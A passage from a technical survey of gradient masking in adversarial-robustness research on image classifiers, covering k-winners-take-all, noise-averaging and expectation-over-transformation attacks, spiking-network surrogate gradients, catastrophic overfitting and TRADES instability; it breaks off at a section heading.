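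An attacker can also replace the whole model with a differentiable substitute. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) add random noise of various strengths to the images they want to attack, record the defended model's logits, and train an ordinary network to reproduce them. From these noisy images, the substitute learns how the logits change around each original. They then attack the substitute with the Carlini–Wagner loss and check each candidate on the real model. They report that this broke thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 with small changes to the images, using only the logits and no knowledge of the defence.

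Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed gradients through one differentiable diffusion purifier, used them to make adversarial images, and tested those images on other preprocessors, including filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion purifiers. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker didn't need the derivative of the preprocessor being attacked, but did need a copy of the classifier behind it, which was the same in every test.

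## What happens when the activation function is discontinuous?

Rounding and similar defences act at one point in the computation, where an attacker can look for a single differentiable substitute. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) instead puts a discontinuity into every layer. This defence masks gradients on purpose, to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

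An activation function is the simple operation that a network applies to each layer's outputs before passing them on. The usual choice, ReLU, treats every value separately. The k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) compares all the values in a layer and keeps only the $k$ largest:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

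Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio γ and set $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$ for a layer with $N$ outputs. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 outputs keeps its 100 largest values and sets the other 900 to zero. The function takes little extra computation and works with ordinary training methods.

### How a tiny change becomes a large jump

Suppose a k-winners-take-all layer with $k = 2$, which keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to zero, is applied to (3.00, 2.01, 2.00), and a unit in the next layer gives these values the weights (0, 5, −5). The winners are 3.00 and 2.01, so the unit computes 5 × 2.01 = 10.05. If the second value falls by 0.01 and the third rises by 0.01, the third replaces the second as a winner, and the unit computes −5 × 2.01 = −10.05. The gradient at the starting point is (0, 5, 0), which predicts a fall of only 0.05. With ReLU and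 the same weights, the output would have moved from 0.05 to −0.05.

At the moment of the swap, the two competing values are equal. If their common value is $v$, the output jumps by

$$(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})\, v,$$

or about −20 in the example. Since $v$ is the $k$-th largest value in the layer, a smaller $k$ makes the jumps larger. However, it also tends to make them rarer. Xiao and colleagues found that lowering γ to about 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD at little cost to ordinary accuracy, and that going lower sharply reduced both.

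They prove two theorems about a single layer with random weights. According to one, if the layer is wide enough, any input that differs from a given input by more than a small amount almost certainly has a different set of winners. Changes of overall scale don't count, because they leave the ranking unchanged. The wider the layer, the smaller the change needed. Even a short attack step is therefore likely to cross jumps that the gradient does not reflect.

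The other theorem addresses how such a network can learn when training also follows gradients. In a wide enough layer, the sets of winners for different training images do not overlap, so the weights used for one image can change without affecting the others. In real networks the sets overlap somewhat, but a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few images. The training loss is a sum over many images, so it still changes smoothly. An attacker who works on one image still faces the jumps, because the loss is not summed over many images.

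### The case against BPDA

BPDA requires a smooth approximation of the component it replaces, and Xiao and colleagues knew of none for k-WTA. They argued that even if someone found one, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would quickly accumulate. A slightly wrong ranking in an early layer can change the winners in all later layers, so the approximate gradient would soon be the gradient of a different computation.

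This argument is stronger here than it would be for fine rounding, where the identity function is a reasonable stand-in. In the example above, nearly identical inputs give outputs 20 apart, and no gently sloping function can match both. k-WTA also already has an exact derivative between swaps, 1 for the winners and 0 for the rest, so BPDA has no missing derivative to supply. However, that derivative stops being useful at the next swap.

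### Two evaluations of the same networks

Xiao and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with 40 steps of PGD and three other gradient-based attacks of 20 steps each, all without repetitions. Their only black-box test was a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked two of the released networks with a different method at nearly the same budget, 8/255.

| Network | No attack | Strongest attack by Xiao and colleagues | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
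|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed figure for the last network as 50.0%.)

Xiao and colleagues had considered whether their own attacks were failing. Black-box attacks can do better than white-box ones when a defence obfuscates its gradients, but theirs did worse. The ordinary k-WTA network kept 71.2% accuracy against adversarial examples made on a second, independently trained copy of it, and 13.1% against white-box attacks.

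Tramèr and colleagues reply that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally when trained from different starting weights. But between two copies of an ordinary ReLU network, the transfer attack left only 4.8% accuracy. Perhaps k-WTA networks differ more from each other than ReLU networks do, or perhaps PGD found poor adversarial examples on the copy because its gradients were just as misleading. In either case, the transfer attack would be weak even if the target were not robust.

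Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated strongly instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved an image by at most 0.1% in a random direction and plotted the margin. The plot showed roughly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient was correct within each flat stretch but contained no information about the jumps.

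The attack that worked took 100 steps, and at each step it averaged over 20,000 copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget. Attacking one image therefore took two million noisy copies. Xiao and colleagues' standard training used twice as many images, in 80 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

### Why averaging over noise works

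Expectation over transformation averages over randomness that the defence introduces. Here the network is deterministic and the attacker adds the noise, in order to replace the jagged loss with a smoothed one:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(f(x+\delta), y)\big].$$

To find the slope of $L_\sigma$, write the average as an integral over noisy images $u = x + \delta$, each weighted by a Gaussian density centred on $x$. Moving $x$ changes the weights but not the loss at any given $u$. The derivative of the density with respect to $x$ is the density times $(u - x)/\sigma^2$, which gives

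$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, L(f(x+\delta), y)\big] = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta\,\big(L(f(x+\delta), y) - L(f(x-\delta), y)\big)\Big].$$

The last form averages finite differences. The attacker compares the loss at two opposite points around $x$ and favours the direction of the higher one. The formula uses only values of the loss, so it holds even if the loss is discontinuous. A high smoothed loss means the loss is high at many points around $x$, so increasing the smoothed loss is likely to lead the attack to a misclassified image.

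Averaging backpropagated gradients over the same noise gives a different result because it leaves out the jumps. In the three-value example, let $t$ be the amount by which the second value falls and the third rises. The output is $5(2.01 - t)$ until the swap at $t = 0.005$ and $-5(2.00 + t)$ afterwards, so its slope is −5 on both sides. The average slope is also −5 for any amount of noise, because the chance that a sample lands exactly on the jump is zero. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, however, the slope of the smoothed output at $t = 0$ is about −711, of which the jump contributes about −706. Both slopes are negative here, but they can have opposite signs in a real network, where the output can rise between jumps and fall at them, or the reverse.

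Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack inconsistently. They propose a black-box attack that queries the model and estimates gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages backpropagated gradients. The text is probably right, because the formula pairs each perturbation with its opposite and divides by σ. This makes sense for finite differences, but a plain average of gradients has no reason to divide by σ. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial that adapts the attack for the SecML-Torch library, also describes it as a finite-difference method.

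The tutorial attacks five images on an adversarially trained k-WTA network. Standard PGD broke none of them. A version that returned the best point it found instead of the last one broke two, since a search on a jagged loss can pass through an adversarial example and leave it. Averaging over 300 samples per step broke four. Five images are too few for a reliable percentage, but the attacks rank in the expected order.

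The finite-difference estimate needs many samples because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each pair of opposite points measures the slope in only one random direction. If the loss were linear, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient would be about 0.87 with 10,000 pairs and about 0.22 with 150. An attack that uses 150 pairs can still work over many steps, but each step is much less accurate.

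Xiao and colleagues' argument against BPDA does not apply to this attack. The attack smooths the final loss without replacing any layer with an approximation, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. Averaging also gives the attacker an advantage that training already had, because no single jump matters much in a sum. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise for the reader to determine whether k-WTA has a smooth approximation good enough for BPDA.

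### Attackers without the weights

A finite-difference attack needs only the model's scores, so an attacker with enough queries could run it without the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) studied an approach that needs fewer queries, testing it on nine defences, including k-WTA. The attacker trains a substitute network on the labels that the defended model gives to training images, then attacks the substitute.

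On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that defences need both white-box and black-box tests. The seven-of-nine count describes the defences as a group, so it is much weaker evidence about k-WTA than the white-box result.

### Why adversarial training got worse

The ReLU network with adversarial training kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The k-WTA network trained the same way fell to 0.16%. A stronger attack would probably lower the ReLU figure a little, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have generally kept 40% or more under strong attacks. k-WTA therefore seems to have removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

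The most likely reason is that training used the same kind of attack that failed in the evaluation. Xiao and colleagues generated their training examples with eight steps of PGD. On a k-WTA network, those steps follow misleading gradients, so the network mostly learns to resist perturbations that were not very harmful. In their plots, adversarial training narrowed the range of the loss around an image but left the loss surface as spiky as before, which is consistent with this explanation. Networks with thermometer encoding had also done worse than plain adversarial training when they were trained on a weak attack.

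The jumps may themselves make the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that large fluctuations in the logits create errors close to images that a smoother network would classify confidently. Separating the two causes would require training a k-WTA network on examples from the averaging attack, which is hardly practical because each attack step uses 20,000 noisy copies.

### Networks built from threshold units

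Some networks have discontinuous activation functions for reasons unrelated to defence. A spiking neural network imitates biological neurons, mainly to save energy on specialised chips. Each unit keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, of its input over several time steps. It sends a 1 (a spike) when the total exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. A binarised network restricts each unit's output to two values, such as −1 and +1. In both kinds, a unit's output is a step function whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

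Training needs a gradient too, so designers replace each unit's derivative with a smooth bump around the threshold, called a surrogate gradient. This amounts to BPDA in every layer and, for spiking networks, at every time step. Xiao and colleagues had predicted that such an attack would fail on a k-WTA network because errors would accumulate. In spiking networks, the surrogates are accurate enough for training and often for attacks. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven of them, keeping the real network on the forward pass. The choice of surrogate strongly affected how often attacks succeeded, although earlier work had found that it mattered little for training. The worst surrogate varied between experiments.

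A surrogate gradient is also a form of noise averaging. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives one by adding random noise to a single unit's potential $u$ and averaging the finite differences of its output. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the threshold is $\theta$, the result is a bell curve:

$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(u-\theta)^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

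The attack on k-WTA smoothed the loss of the whole network, whereas a surrogate smooths each unit separately. The surrogate needs far less computation, since one backward pass replaces thousands of evaluations, but it brings back the problem of errors that build up between layers.

### How sharp should a surrogate be?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, argue that a fixed surrogate is a poor compromise. A common choice, for a unit whose potential is $x$ above or below its threshold, is

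$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1 + (\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x)^2\big]}.$$

A large α makes the bump narrow, which matches the real step more closely but leaves the slope nearly zero for most units. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, the slope is about 0.05 when α = 4 and 0.002 when α = 100. Multiplying such small factors through many layers makes the gradient vanish. A small α avoids this but approximates the step less accurately.

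Their remedy is to give every unit its own α, at every time step and for every image, based on a running average of its distance from the threshold during the attack. Let $\bar{u}$ be that average and $A$ the share of the bump's area that lies within that distance on either side of the threshold. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{\pi \bar{u}} \tan\!\Big(\frac{\pi A}{2}\Big).$$

With $A = 0.87$, a unit that is typically 0.5 from its threshold gets α ≈ 6, and one that is typically 0.05 away gets α ≈ 61. Each bump is therefore about as sharp as it can be without cutting off its unit. (The full method adds a small correction for how much the distance varies.)

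The table shows how often attacks succeeded on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The attacks in all three columns use the same search algorithm and differ only in how they compute the gradient. HART is an earlier method based on the rate and timing of spikes.

| Type of spiking network | Surrogate from training | HART | Adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky units, whose potential decays over time | 75.1% | 79.5% | 88.4% |
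| Units without decay | 76.5% | 65.2% | 90.5% |
| Parallel units, with no reset after a spike | 78.6% | 43.4% | 98.6% |
| Leaky units with randomly encoded input | 60.6% | 63.6% | 62.8% |

For the parallel units, the share of failed attacks dropped from 21.4% to 1.4%, so most of the apparent robustness came from the gradient used in the attack. HART did worst on the same network, probably because its derivation assumes a different kind of unit. On randomly encoded input, where the attack also had to average over the encoding, HART was slightly better than the adaptive surrogate, so no single method was best on every network.

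The number of steps also matters. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reported that an attack based on firing rates beat the ordinary surrogate attack. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with 100 steps. They suggest that earlier comparisons favored methods that raise the loss quickly at first, because they used only 10 steps. With the adaptive surrogate, the attack success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps. Adversarial training of spiking networks typically uses 5 to 10 steps and the training surrogate, which Wang and colleagues conclude severely weakens the training, much as weak PGD did for k-WTA.

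### Claims that spiking networks are naturally robust

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) had already warned that attacks using only the training surrogate could make spiking networks wrongly seem more robust than ordinary ones. It therefore attacked with surrogates of several shapes and counted an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) did the same, but its main PGD attacks took only 10 steps per surrogate, which is probably far too few given Wang and colleagues' results.

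*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one family of undefended spiking networks matched several published defences. It attributes this to sparse input gradients, in which most entries are zero or close to it, and cites the gradients' size as evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is not very convincing for a spiking network, because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and any measured gradient depends partly on the surrogate. A sparse gradient may mean only that the surrogate has cut off most units. Attacks with several surrogates and many more steps would be a better test.

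Spiking networks trained with local learning rules have a different problem. During training, fixed random matrices replace the network's own weights in carrying the error signal backwards. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that attacks based on these local gradients could be ineffective, and computed the gradients on a surrogate model instead. An attacker has no reason to use the random matrices, because they are only used for training.

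### A spiking detector that keeps reporting objects

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked four spiking networks that locate and label objects in photographs. Such attacks usually make ordinary detectors report almost nothing. One spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, kept more than 70% of its detections under ten-step PGD at 8/255, but nearly all of them were wrong. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. An ordinary detector with a similar design lost 99.6% of its detections under the same attack.

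8-bit and 4-bit versions of that ordinary detector also lost their detections, so moderate rounding does not seem to cause the effect. Kang and Baek did not test 2-bit networks, which are closer to binarised ones.

The results for EMS-YOLO look odd when set side by side:

| Attack | Detections removed | Relative fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
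| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Kang and Baek acknowledge that a stronger search doing less damage looks like a sign of obfuscated gradients, but they reject that explanation for three reasons. Transfer attacks had no effect, while white-box attacks did a lot of damage. More attack steps removed more detections. And an attack that also disturbed the membrane potentials made a difference only on EMS-YOLO, which they take as proof that that model's gradients carry information.

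None of these reasons is conclusive. Xiao and colleagues made the same argument from weak transfer attacks, and their defence's accuracy fell to 0%. The membrane attack increased the fall in mAP only from 92.0% to 94.4%, which shows at most that the gradients carry some information.

The detection counts suggest the opposite. The attack is designed to minimise the detector's total confidence, which should remove detections. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a good search should do at least as well with the larger budget. Instead, the share of detections removed fell from 75.4% to 29.0%, and a longer attack with adaptive steps raised it to 89.0%. The number of detections is not an exact measure of total confidence, but the ten-step attack was probably failing to minimise that confidence.

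The collapse in accuracy is real, since the altered images do fool the detector. But it is unclear whether the surviving false detections reflect how spiking hardware computes, as Kang and Baek suggest, or a search that stopped too early. An attack that estimates slopes from the detector's outputs would help decide between these explanations, but Kang and Baek leave query-based attacks to future work.

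## How else can a gradient mislead an attack?

A gradient can be wrong by chance when the defence makes new random choices on every run. It can also be correct and still point away from the adversarial examples. Training can cause this second problem even in an ordinary differentiable network with no suspicious components.

### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Write $f_r$ for a classifier that makes the random choices $r$. The attacker knows how the defence draws $r$ but not which $r$ it will draw for the finished image, so the sensible aim is a change that works on average. The gradient of the average loss is

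$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

The first step works because an average is a weighted sum, which can be differentiated term by term. This requires that the weights not depend on $x$ and that each $f_r$ change without jumps. The second condition fails for k-winners-take-all, so the attack on it had to average losses instead of gradients. The second step replaces the full average with $n$ random draws, each taking one forward and one backward pass. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

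A single draw is an unbiased estimate of this gradient but often a very noisy one. Suppose the slope for one pixel is normally distributed over the draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging $n$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the average has the right sign 62% of the time with 10 draws and 84% with 100.

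Unlike a single-step attack, a long attack does some of this averaging by itself. If PGD takes 100 steps with one draw each, and neither the mean slope nor the edge of the box interferes, the pixel ends up on the correct side about 79% of the time.

How much the averaging matters depends on how different the draws are. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built ensembles that pick one of three networks at random for each prediction. When all three were ordinary ResNet-18 networks, PGD without averaging reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 2%, because the same changes fooled all three. They also combined three different architectures, each adversarially trained at 2/255. PGD left this ensemble with 64% accuracy, but the individual networks with only 30% on average. A version of AutoAttack with averaging reduced the ensemble's accuracy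 to 29%.

### Stochastic activation pruning, and random resizing and padding

Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 relied mainly on randomness. One of these, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of each layer's values to zero, with probabilities that depend on the values' size, and scales up the rest. Dhillon and colleagues, who designed it, had tested it only with single gradient steps, each based on one random draw.

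Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients of ten draws at every step. The sum is not quite the true gradient here, because the probability of dropping a value depends on the image, but it was close enough for the attack to work. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under a stricter criterion, which counts an attack as successful only if the defence misclassifies the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

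The other defence, by Xie and colleagues, rescales a 299-by-299 ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. The strongest attack they tried optimised the image against a small fixed set of patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They thought an attack over many more patterns was computationally impossible and doubted that it would converge.

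The attacker can get an unbiased estimate of the average gradient by sampling a few new patterns at each step, instead of going through all of them. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, and the defence gave the attacker's chosen label ten times out of ten.

### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging removes noise but not bias. Let $g$ be the direction that would help the attack, $b$ the difference between the average gradient and $g$, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of one draw. The expected squared error of an average of $n$ draws is then

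$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g_n - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more draws shrinks only the second term. Suppose the mean slope in the pixel example were −0.1 when the useful direction is upwards. One draw would then mislead the attacker 54% of the time, and the average of 100 draws would do so 84% of the time.

Maximising the average loss can mislead an attack even when the average is exact. Suppose a two-class defence makes one of two equally likely random draws, and misclassifies the image whenever the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. One change to the image gives losses of 10 and 0.1, and another gives 1 and 1. The first has the higher average, 5.05 against 1, but it fools the defence only half the time, while the second fools it every time. In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of fault in several evaluations, where the loss was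 a poor proxy for success and even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

### A defence that shifts the apparent gradient

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) presents a defence that deliberately introduces a bias. It targets attackers who can query a model for its class probabilities but cannot see its weights. These attackers either estimate slopes from differences between scores or make random changes and keep those that help. Both kinds try to lower $f$, the highest probability minus the second highest.

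The defence leaves the classifier alone and alters the probabilities that it returns. If $\tilde f$ is the same quantity computed from the altered probabilities, the defence approximately solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

where $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ are the original and altered probabilities and $\xi$ is 0.5 in the experiments. The top label stays the same, so ordinary accuracy does too. There is no randomness, and an attacker who repeats a query gets the same answer.

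On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image, six attacks succeeded on 80% to 99% of images without the defence and on 1% to 39% with it. The success rate of Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image, fell from 99.4% to 30.7% under an ℓ∞ budget. Its successful runs took only 11 queries on average, which suggests that the other runs got stuck rather than needing slightly more time.

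The explanation is less well supported than these figures. Javeri and colleagues' theory requires a negative inner product between the true and apparent gradients, meaning an angle of more than 90°. But the mean angles they report for ten ImageNet images range from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°, and those for ten CIFAR-10 images average 25° to 28° along the attack. At 50°, a small step along the apparent gradient still makes 64% of the progress of an equal step along the true gradient. A random search with small steps would make the wrong decision about 28% of the time (the angle divided by 180°). Their other theorem shows that an upper bound on the attacker's remaining gradient grows, but a looser upper bound does not prove that the attacker needs more queries. They acknowledge that the measured angles do not establish what causes the robustness.

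Their tests against informed attackers are also weak. On an ImageNet vision transformer, an attack that averages ten answers per query succeeded 24.0% of the time, and one that reverses direction when progress stalls succeeded 30.1% of the time. Ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on that network under the ℓ∞ budget. Averaging was bound to do badly because the ten answers are identical, which wastes nine of every ten queries. Neither attack uses knowledge of how this defence computes its bias.

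The defence also has a narrow threat model. An attacker with the weights can differentiate the unaltered classifier, one who uses only the predicted labels sees no difference, and a transfer attack doesn't need the scores. For legitimate users, the defence adds about 15% to the running time and distorts the reported probabilities. On ImageNet the average distortion was 0.58, above the nominal limit of 0.5.

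### How single-step training can spoil the gradient

A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. The classic example comes from adversarial training with a single gradient step, which is much cheaper than training with PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, expressed the two ways of reaching a low training loss in formulas. If $x_{\text{step}}$ is the image that the single-step attack produces, a robust network has

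$$L(f(x_{\text{step}}), y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y) \approx 0,$$

while a network that makes the attack miss has

$$L(f(x_{\text{step}}), y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

The training loss is equally low in both cases. The second case is possible because the attack uses the gradient of the network being trained, so changing the weights can also change the attack.

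A small ripple in the loss around the original input is enough to mislead a single-step attack. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 8/255 in either direction, and the loss is high at −8/255 and zero at +8/255. If the loss rises slightly toward +8/255 within a tiny distance of the original value, the attack steps all the way to +8/255 and fails. An attacker who first moves the pixel a little at random gets out of the ripple and finds the slope that leads to −8/255.

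They tested this on an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with single-step attacks. The single step achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary copy of the network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the image fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger on the adversarially trained network (0.17) than on the ordinary one (0.10), so the loss had not become flat. Instead, the gradient had become worse at predicting the loss beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image.

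Transfer attacks confirmed this. At a budget of 16/256, examples from an ordinary Inception v4 network gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for a white-box single step. Adding a small random step before the gradient step also made the white-box attack much stronger. Tramèr, Kurakin and their colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot influence. They claimed only that the resulting networks were robust to black-box attacks.

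### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training is still popular because it is fast, but it can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Midway through training, accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under the single-step attack keeps rising. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this collapse in a CIFAR-10 network using checkpoints every few dozen batches.

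In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction dropped from 0.82 to zero. Measured robustness under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 instead rose to 86%. That attack was a poor test at a budget of 8/255 in any case, because its steps add up to only 6/255. By the end, the training attack was doing so little that the network was in effect training on clean images.

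Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. This fits the account of two solutions with similar training losses and explains why training does not return to the earlier solution.

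Later methods also have this problem. Pan counts 11 CIFAR-10 runs with catastrophic overfitting in the published results of a benchmark of 21 fast training methods. Pan's own method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs until Pan added a rule that resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops. With the rule, no run collapsed, and the CIFAR-10 networks had 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

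Others have tried random starts, larger noise, penalties that keep the gradient aligned across the perturbation box, and adaptive step sizes, all of which *SORA* (2026) reviews. Researchers don't agree on what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several competing explanations and proposes another, that the network responds to the training perturbation much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger.

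### Masking under TRADES

Training with a multi-step attack does not rule out masking. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the image changes. The second term resembles adversarial logit pairing, which had already turned out to distort the loss surface.

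Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed between runs. The table compares two of these networks at 8/255.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
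| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks better on clean images and under PGD, but it is at most about half as robust as the regular one appears to be. Researchers commonly pick their best network by its accuracy under PGD, which would lead them to choose the wrong one. A guard like Pan's would not help, because accuracy under PGD barely changes when the masking begins.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made masking more likely. On CIFAR-10, masking appeared in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at higher β. The original TRADES network for CIFAR-10 used β = 6, so these results do not cast much doubt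 on it. They are more relevant to people who lower β to gain ordinary accuracy on a harder dataset.

During the unstable phase, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which suggests the same failure as in single-step training. Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever the attack stopped converging. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in regular runs.

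No one knows how common such masking is across the field. *Auto-ART* reports that 92% of a detector's alarms were correct, but this figure does not measure the share of models with masked gradients.

### A differentiable front end with misleading gradients

The most extreme case of learned masking comes from Boytsov and colleagues, who placed a small denoising network in front of a frozen, ordinary classifier. This design should be easy to attack, because the denoiser is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output meant to help gradients flow. They trained the denoiser on PGD examples for one epoch or less, at a tiny learning rate of about $10^{-6}$.

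The table shows the accuracy of three such models, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The test sets had only 500 and 200 images, respectively.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 97% | 70% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 88% | 96% | 68% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 75% | 85% | 28% |
| PGD with slopes from finite differences | 5% | 10% | 23% |
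| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| PGD that ignores the front end's derivative | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Boytsov and colleagues give three reasons for blaming the gradients. First, the attacks that used only scores did far better than those that used gradients, even though the finite-difference attack had just ten steps and one start. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD was the stronger attack, as usual, with accuracy at 42% under PGD and 53% under finite differences. Second, accuracy fell too slowly as the allowed perturbation grew, and it stayed above zero even when the attacker could replace the whole image. Third, an attack that treated the front end as the identity function on the backward pass broke the models completely.

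That last attack applies BPDA to a component that already has a derivative. In the evaluation of Sabre, the same substitution hid a vulnerability because the real derivative worked better for the attack, but here the substitute worked better. An evaluator can't tell from the architecture alone which one will work better and has to try both.

Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients and found no undefined or infinite values, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01, so numerical faults don't explain the result. They don't identify the mechanism, but it may be the same as in single-step training, since distorting the gradient requires a much smaller change to the weights than removing the adversarial examples does.

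Randomness made this masking harder to detect. Boytsov and colleagues combined three models, each with a front end and a classifier they had adversarially trained at 2/255, and chose one at random for each query. Accuracy was 90.8% under gradient attacks with averaging followed by Square Attack, but 18.2% on examples computed on the classifiers without the front ends. The random choice disrupts a search that compares scores from successive queries, because the scores may come from different models. Averaging removes the noise that this choice adds to the gradients, but the mean gradient is still misleading.

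### Gradient traps

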